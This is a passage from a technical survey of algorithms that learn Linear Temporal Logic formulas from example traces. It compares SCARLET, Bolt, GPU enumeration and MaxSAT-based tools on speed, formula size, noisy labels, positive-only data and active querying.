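Raha and colleagues report their fullest tests in an extended version of *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, a paper they first posted in 2021. They compared SCARLET with FLIE, the 2018 tool, and with a modified version of SYSLITE, which enumerates formulas in order of size. To be fair to those two tools, they switched off the "until" operator. Each tool had 900 seconds per sample.

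| | SCARLET | FLIE | SYSLITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeouts on 256 new samples | 13 | 85 | 36 |
| Average size where none timed out | 3.21 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Timeouts on 98 older samples | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| Average size where none timed out | 4.13 | 3.84 | 3.84 |

SCARLET was faster than FLIE on every new sample and faster than SYSLITE on all but eight. It doesn't guarantee a smallest formula but usually finds one. All three tools finished on 170 of the samples, and on 150 of those SCARLET's formula was as small as the others'.

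The formulas in these results averaged three or four nodes, so the results are weak evidence about large formulas. Raha and colleagues tested large formulas separately with two patterns from robot planning: visiting n regions in any order (F a₁ ∧ … ∧ F aₙ) and in a fixed order (F(a₁ ∧ F(a₂ ∧ …))). They went up to n = 5, where both patterns have 14 nodes. SCARLET again did better than the other two tools, but its running time grew almost exponentially with formula size.

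According to the abstract, SCARLET can learn formulas "an order of magnitude larger than previous methods". That seems generous, since FLIE and SYSLITE struggled with formulas of size eight, and Bathie and colleagues say SCARLET cannot reliably learn formulas larger than 15. This would make the gain closer to a factor of two.

SCARLET handles large numbers of traces better. With three regions and traces of ten steps, it could handle 50,000 traces when the regions could be visited in any order. It began to fail at 6,000 when the order was fixed, because it had to find a directed formula of length three instead of joining three of length one. Its running time grew roughly linearly with the number of traces and quadratically with their length.

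In the comparisons above and the tests with regions, SCARLET had found a consistent formula even when it timed out. For five regions in any order, it found the original formula in 0.7 seconds on average, then spent the rest of its time searching unsuccessfully for a smaller one. On the 243 new samples where it finished, it found its final formula after 10.8 seconds on average and stopped after 25.2. A user who interrupts the search cannot know whether it would have found a smaller formula.

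### Are decision trees readable?

In 2018, Neider and Gavran joined small formulas in a decision tree and argued that people find such trees easy to follow. For SCARLET, Raha, Neider and colleagues tried decision trees for Boolean set cover, but found that the greedy method was faster and gave smaller formulas. They call the trees' formulas "prohibitively larger and therefore not useful for explanations".

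The trees in the 2018 paper were small, and a solver had already minimised each formula in them, whereas SCARLET builds its trees by choosing from a large collection of directed formulas. A standard tree learner picks formulas that separate the traces well, regardless of their length, which may explain why the resulting formulas are large. Raha and colleagues do not report their sizes.

Trees have the advantage of always ending in a consistent formula, though often only after a very long time. Neither paper tested readability, but if smaller formulas are easier to read, the greedy method's smaller output is some evidence in its favour.

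### Faster tools since SCARLET

Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger (2024), in *LTL learning on GPUs*, returned to enumerating formulas by size, but on graphics processors, which carry out many simple operations in parallel. Their algorithm stores a formula's truth values as rows of bits, one row per trace, and computes the rows for a new formula with a few operations on whole rows. For X φ, for example, it shifts the rows for φ one step to the left. If two formulas have the same rows, it keeps only one, since they are equivalent on the sample.

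In slides about this work, Valizadeh and colleagues say that enumeration solves small cases but "scaling is unsolved". For larger cases, the algorithm splits the sample into parts, finds a formula for each part and joins the results. The combined formula is consistent with the sample, but a smaller one may exist.

Bolt, the 2025 tool by Bathie and colleagues, combines this enumeration with Boolean set cover and runs on an ordinary processor. It tries all LTLf formulas up to size eight, including those with "until". If none is consistent with the sample, it uses "and" and "or" to combine them. From then on, only the formulas' values at the first step of each trace matter, so Bolt discards the rest and merges many formulas whose remaining values are the same. It also drops many formulas that are no smaller than another one and classify no additional trace correctly. It then builds combinations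 in order of size, keeping the 100 best of each size. If this fails too, it splits the sample. Splitting always leads to an answer eventually if the available formulas separate every positive trace from every negative one, which Neider and Gavran's decision trees also require.

Bathie and colleagues ran Bolt and SCARLET on 15,595 tasks with a limit of 60 seconds each. These are the totals and five of the ten families:

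| Tasks | Number | Solved by SCARLET | Solved by Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 |
| Ordered Sequence: a₀ U (a₁ U (a₂ …)) | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 |
| Subword: conditions in a fixed order | 1,256 | 532 | 1,182 |
| Subset: F a₀ ∧ F a₁ ∧ F a₂ … | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 |
| Hamming: one positive trace and slightly altered copies | 500 | 3 | 304 |
| Nim: rules of a game | 63 | 23 | 22 |

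Bolt was more than 100 times faster than SCARLET on over 70% of the tasks, and its formula was no larger on 98%. Some of this speed may come from Bolt being written in Rust and SCARLET in Python. A third of Bolt's lead in solved tasks comes from Ordered Sequence, whose formulas use the "until" operator, which SCARLET lacks. SCARLET did better on Subset, where the target formulas combine directed formulas of length one and so suit its search. But Bolt solved more than twice as many tasks as SCARLET on Subword, which also suits directed formulas.

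The GPU algorithm cannot take traces of 64 steps or more, which excludes 4,557 of the tasks. On the other 11,038, it still solved more than Bolt, with 10,948 against 10,259. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on trace length and available hardware.

Fijalkow helped develop SCARLET, the GPU algorithm and Bolt; of these, Neider worked only on SCARLET. The same small group of researchers has therefore both built and compared the fastest tools, though Bathie and colleagues published their code and tasks for others to check.

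### Are larger formulas still readable?

Bathie and colleagues measured running time and formula size. Neither they nor Raha and colleagues tested the formulas on readers, so these studies don't show whether people can use the larger formulas that the tools produce.

A formula's size alone is a poor guide to how easy it is to read. F a₁ ∧ … ∧ F a₅ has 14 nodes, but it is a list of five places to visit. p U q has only three, yet many of the students whom Greenman and colleagues surveyed misread it. Boolean set cover tends to produce lists like the first formula, made of short temporal statements that a reader can take one at a time. However, the algorithm picks each statement because it helps to sort the traces, so the statements need not match separate requirements that an engineer would recognise.

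A large formula can also be organised by fixing its outline in advance. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) presents GR1MINE, which learns formulas in which the system guarantees certain things if the environment behaves in certain ways. It builds on FLIE's encoding, but the outline fixes the temporal operators, so the solver does not have to choose them. FLIE, SCARLET and Bolt all return a single formula that is not divided into environment behaviour and system guarantees. This division could help a reader see who is responsible for what, but it brings back a kind of template.

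Larger formulas can also overfit the sample more easily. This is clearest in the Hamming tasks, whose designers made the negative traces by changing a few bits of one positive trace, so there is no general rule to discover. Bolt solves 304 of these tasks and SCARLET solves three. That is impressive as a search result, but an engineer would learn little from the formulas.

Bolt keeps the 2018 guarantee for short formulas. It tries them in order of size, so any answer with up to eight nodes is as small as possible for the operators Bolt uses. Above eight nodes, it may return a long formula where FLIE would have run out of time. An engineer who receives a formula with forty nodes has reason to suspect that the good traces share no simple property, or that the chosen propositions cannot express one.

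## When the examples do not settle the formula

A short formula that fits every trace can still be the wrong one. In the toy server example, F a fitted the sample and was smaller than G(r → F a), which the designer may have meant. Several formulas can also tie for smallest, as X p and F p did.

Raha and colleagues point out that when researchers test learning tools on random traces, labeled by whether they satisfy a chosen formula, a much smaller formula can often separate the positive traces from the negative ones. A learner that always returns a smallest formula then cannot return the original.

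More informative traces would help, but an engineer has to work with the traces available. There may be too few of them, they may all be positive, or some may be mislabeled.

### Wrong labels

If someone mislabels a good execution as bad, a consistent formula must reject it while accepting others much like it. The formula therefore has to mention some accidental detail that sets this execution apart, which makes the formula larger and the search longer.

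Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, allow the formula to misclassify some traces. They keep most of the 2018 SAT encoding but divide its constraints into hard ones, which every solution must satisfy, and soft ones, which a solution may violate. The rules for building a well-formed formula and computing its truth values are hard. The requirement that each trace gets the right label is soft, with weight 1/N for each of the N traces. A MaxSAT solver satisfies all the hard constraints and maximizes the total weight of the satisfied soft ones, which equals the share of traces that the formula classifies correctly.

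The user chooses a threshold κ, the largest share of traces that the formula may misclassify. The algorithm again tries sizes in increasing order and stops when the best formula of the current size is within the threshold. It therefore returns a smallest formula within the threshold.

Gaglione and colleagues tested this on 148 samples generated from common patterns, and on copies in which they flipped up to 5% of the labels. Each run had a time limit of 900 seconds. In the table, a formula's size is its number of distinct subformulas.

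| Method | Timeouts, correct labels | Average size | Timeouts, flipped labels | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 algorithm (SAT) | 36 | 3.76 | 124 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 2.86 | 87 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 2.59 | 40 | 2.54 |
| Decision tree of MaxSAT formulas, κ = 0.05 | 7 | 30.91 | 38 | 56.55 |

The 2018 algorithm timed out on most of the samples with flipped labels, while MaxSAT with κ = 0.1 finished on nearly three quarters of them. But part of this gain comes from accepting simpler formulas. The formulas also became smaller on the samples with correct labels, where any formula smaller than the smallest consistent one must misclassify at least one trace. Gaglione and colleagues compare running times and formula sizes, which do not show how often the learner recovered the original formula.

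The decision tree, set here to accept rough splits, was the fastest method on the samples with correct labels. Its formulas had about 31 distinct subformulas on average, and about 57 when labels were flipped, which is more than most people would want to read.

With a threshold, the learner can also miss the behaviour the engineer is looking for. If only one trace in a hundred is positive, the formula "false" misclassifies only 1% of the sample. Gaglione and colleagues addressed this problem in building decision trees by giving the positive traces half of the total weight and the negative traces the other half, so that "false" misclassifies half of the sample by weight. The basic MaxSAT algorithm also accepts such weights, and an engineer studying a rare failure would benefit from using them.

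SCARLET needs only a small change to tolerate errors, which is to accept a formula that misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the traces. Raha and colleagues compared it with the MaxSAT tool on their 256 samples, with ε set to 1%, 5% and 10%, and found SCARLET faster. With both tools, the user has to guess how many labels are wrong.

A recording can be wrong even when its label is right, for example because a sensor failed. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) extends the MaxSAT approach to this case by replacing each recorded trace with the group of all traces that differ from it in at most k truth values. A formula fits a positive recording if it is true of at least one trace in the group, and a negative recording if it is false of at least one. The groups grow quickly as k increases. For a recording of ten steps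 with three propositions, the group has 31 traces when k = 1 and 466 when k = 2.

Fahim and colleagues conclude that their formulas are closer to the originals than the MaxSAT tool's, but none of the formulas in their ten tests is equivalent to the original. In a heating and cooling example, the original formula was G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC), "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step". In three of four tests the method returned G(AC → occupied), "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the rule and leaves out the temperature. Fahim and colleagues also allowed the formula to misclassify between 14% and 25% of the groups, which favours short formulas.

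### Only positive traces

Negative traces can be hard to get. Collecting them from a self-driving car could mean letting it hit pedestrians, and someone who can only run a finished system sees only what it does. But with positive traces alone, the formula "true" is always consistent, even though it gives no information about the system. At the other extreme, a long enough formula can accept the recorded traces and no others.

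*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) avoids both extremes. The user sets a limit n on the number of distinct subformulas. Among the formulas within this limit that are true of every positive trace, the learner looks for one that accepts a minimal set of traces, meaning that no other such formula accepts only part of that set. Roy and colleagues take the idea from Avellaneda and Petrenko, who used it in 2018 to learn automata.

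The two good executions of the toy server, {r}∅{a} and ∅{r}{a}, show how much depends on n. With n = 2, three formulas meet the requirement:

- F a, "an answer eventually comes"
- F r, "a request eventually comes"
- ¬a, "there is no answer at the first step"

None of the three formulas accepts a strictly smaller set of traces than another, so the learner may return any of them. Only F a rejects the bad execution {r}∅∅. If the size limit n is raised to 3, F a no longer qualifies, because XX a ("an answer comes at the third step") also fits both traces and accepts fewer other traces. The learned formula is vague if the limit is too low and overfits if it is too high.

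To find such a formula, the main algorithm of Roy and colleagues starts from "true". It asks a SAT solver for a formula that is true of all the positive traces but rejects something the current formula accepts. If the new formula implies the current one, it is narrower and replaces it. Otherwise the new formula must accept some trace that the current one rejects. The algorithm adds this trace to a list of artificial negative examples and asks again. It stops when the solver shows that no candidate is left. (The paper describes the artificial example the other way round, as a trace that the current formula accepts and the new one rejects. That would not rule out the new formula, so this appears to be a slip.)

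In their experiments, this was on average three times as fast as relying on artificial negative examples alone. Roy and colleagues don't claim that the learner finds the true formula. They cite a 1967 result by Gold that positive examples alone cannot identify an LTLf formula exactly, however many there are.

Ehlers, Gavran and Neider had addressed this problem in 2020 with an algorithm that learns from positive traces for a restricted part of LTL, whose formulas correspond to a simple kind of automaton. Roy and colleagues explain that the algorithm can't cover all of LTL because it depends on these automata.

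### Asking for more labels

If there are too few traces to determine the formula, a learner can query a teacher for more. Neider and Gavran set this as a goal in 2018, and Camacho and McIlraith published such a learner for LTLf in 2019. It finds a smallest formula consistent with the examples so far and submits it to a teacher, who checks whether it is equivalent to the intended formula. If it is not, the teacher supplies a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other, and the learner solves a new SAT problem. The teacher must understand the proposed formula well enough to find its mistakes, and someone who can do that may not need much help writing the intended one.

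Roy and Huang ask the teacher only to label traces. Their learner lists all formulas up to a certain size that are consistent with the labels so far. It picks one as its hypothesis and another as a rival, then searches for a trace that satisfies only one of them. For a U b and F b, the shortest such trace is ∅{b}, which satisfies only F b. The teacher's label rules out every formula inconsistent with it, including the hypothesis or the rival. If no distinguishing trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner discards the rival without asking the teacher.

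In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At some point the learner's hypothesis requires only that a delivery come at some time after each pickup. The learner asks the teacher about the trace {pickup}{pickup}{deliver}. The teacher rejects it, and the learner replaces the hypothesis with the correct formula.

Roy and Huang tested the learner five times on each of 36 target formulas, which had two to seven syntax-tree nodes, counting a negated proposition as one node. For 20 targets, the learner could ask about any trace. For the other 16, it could ask only about traces possible in one of four simulated environments, such as a taxi world. The table shows the results when the learner compared its hypothesis with the smallest rivals first.

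| | Any trace: targets identified | Average labels | Environments: targets identified | Average labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing all rivals | 100 of 100 runs | 16.2 | 80 of 80 runs | 12.5 |
| Comparing only three rivals at a time | 92 of 100 runs | 15.5 | 40 of 80 runs | 8.7 |

The label counts include ten initial traces, so comparing all rivals took only about six further questions on average when any trace was allowed. When it compared only three rivals at a time, the learner sometimes stopped too early because all three were equivalent to its hypothesis.

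In the environments, the learner returned 135 wrong formulas across four ways of ordering the rivals, and 60 random test traces per formula exposed only three of them. Learning from a fixed set of recordings carries the same risk, since a wrong formula can agree with the right one on almost everything the system normally does.

Keeping a list of formulas was also faster than searching with a SAT solver. For targets of size 7, a run took 8.8 seconds on average with the list and 22.4 seconds with the solver. But the list used more memory, about 3.5 gigabytes compared with 0.6 for the SAT version when Roy and Huang let the learner consider formulas up to size 9. Only two of eight SAT runs finished within ten minutes, however.

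The perfect score depends on a teacher that makes no mistakes and on knowing the target's approximate size. Roy and Huang simulated the teacher with a program that knew the target. They also assumed that the target's size was known to within one, so the right formula was always on the list. A single wrong answer from a human would permanently remove the right formula, because the learner discards every formula that is inconsistent with a label. Roy and Huang leave noisy labels and tests with people to future work.

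The learner can also ask for hints in ordinary language, such as whether something required is missing. Correct hints reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16%. When the learner used incorrect hints to narrow its search, it identified the target formula in only 54% to 74% of runs, even when it compared all rival formulas. When it used incorrect hints only to decide which rivals to compare first, it still identified every target.

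An earlier system by Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020) starts from one example trace and an English description. It generates a small set of candidate formulas and asks the user about behaviours that distinguish them. Roy and Huang object that this set may not include the formula the user has in mind.

### Can any set of examples be enough?

Even an engineer who could choose the traces freely usually could not rule out every wrong formula. Take F p, "p eventually holds", and suppose that the longest trace in the sample has five steps. The formula p ∨ X p ∨ XX p ∨ XXX p ∨ XXXX p, "p holds within the first five steps", then agrees with F p on the whole sample. A trace in which p first holds at the sixth step distinguishes the two, but adding the disjunct XXXXX p makes the longer formula fit again.

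ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, work out when this problem arises. They say that a set of examples characterises a formula if every other formula that fits them, within a given part of the logic, is equivalent to it. For instance, if formulas may use only X and ∧, three traces characterise p ∧ X p: {p}{p} as a positive example, and ∅{p} and {p}∅ as negative ones. Once "or" is allowed, (p ∧ X p) ∨ q fits them too.

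For finite traces and at least two propositions, it is known exactly which sets of operators allow every formula to have a finite characterisation. Sets that contain "until" do not, and neither do sets that contain a temporal operator and both "and" and "or". The full languages of FLIE, SCARLET and Bolt therefore include formulas that have no finite characterisation.

Preferring small formulas solves the problem in principle. The formulas that imitate F p become longer as the sample grows, so a learner that tries small formulas first will reach F p before them. More generally, only finitely many formulas are no larger than the target, and for each one that differs from it in meaning, there is a trace that rules it out. Some finite sample therefore leads Neider and Gavran's Algorithm 1 to the target or an equivalent formula, and further correctly labelled traces will not change the meaning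 of its answer. ten Cate and colleagues prove a similar result for LTL with a learner that tries formulas in a fixed order, though the number of traces their proof uses can be exponential.

This is a better argument for minimality than the 2018 paper's appeal to readability alone, but it doesn't much help an engineer with a fixed set of recordings. Without knowing the target, the engineer cannot tell whether the sample already contains the traces that matter. Roy and Huang's learner can stop with certainty only because a known size limit leaves finitely many candidates.

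ten Cate and colleagues also propose richer examples, which they call schematic examples. Each is a pattern that stands for many traces at once. Two of them characterise F(p ∧ q) among all LTLf formulas over p and q:

- Positive: any steps, then a step where p and q both hold, then any steps.
- Negative: any number of steps, none of which has both p and q.

They prove that such patterns are enough for formulas built from "and", "or" and a version of "eventually" that refers only to later steps. They believe, but have not proved, that the patterns are not enough for all of LTLf. Labelling a pattern is also harder than labelling a trace, because the engineer must judge every trace the pattern covers. For F(p ∧ q), the two patterns effectively describe the formula itself.

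### Other logics and other users

Neider and his co-authors have extended the work to logics other than LTL. In 2020, Roy, Fisman and Neider used SAT solving to learn formulas in the Property Specification Language (PSL), an industry standard for hardware. PSL can express "p holds at every second step", which LTL cannot. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) applies the MaxSAT method to signal temporal logic, using data from a robot that pushes objects. For each of four strategies, the learner had to separate 150 traces of that strategy from 150 traces of the others.

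Bordais, Neider and Roy have also studied how hard it is to learn formulas in computation tree logic (CTL), which deals with branching futures, and alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what groups of players can achieve in a game. According to ten Cate and colleagues' summary, learning is NP-complete in both logics if formulas may contain any number of two-argument operators. With a fixed limit on that number, the difficulty depends on the logic and the operators allowed.

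Raha and colleagues list machine learning methods that other groups have applied to the same problem, based on Bayesian inference, graph neural networks and transformers. Fahim and colleagues, at Pennsylvania State University, build directly on the SAT and MaxSAT encodings. They also describe a paper by Ghiorzi and colleagues, *Learning Linear Temporal Properties for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023), which speeds up the learning and uses it to analyse why robots fail at their tasks. This use is close to the debugging for which Neider and Gavran designed their algorithm.
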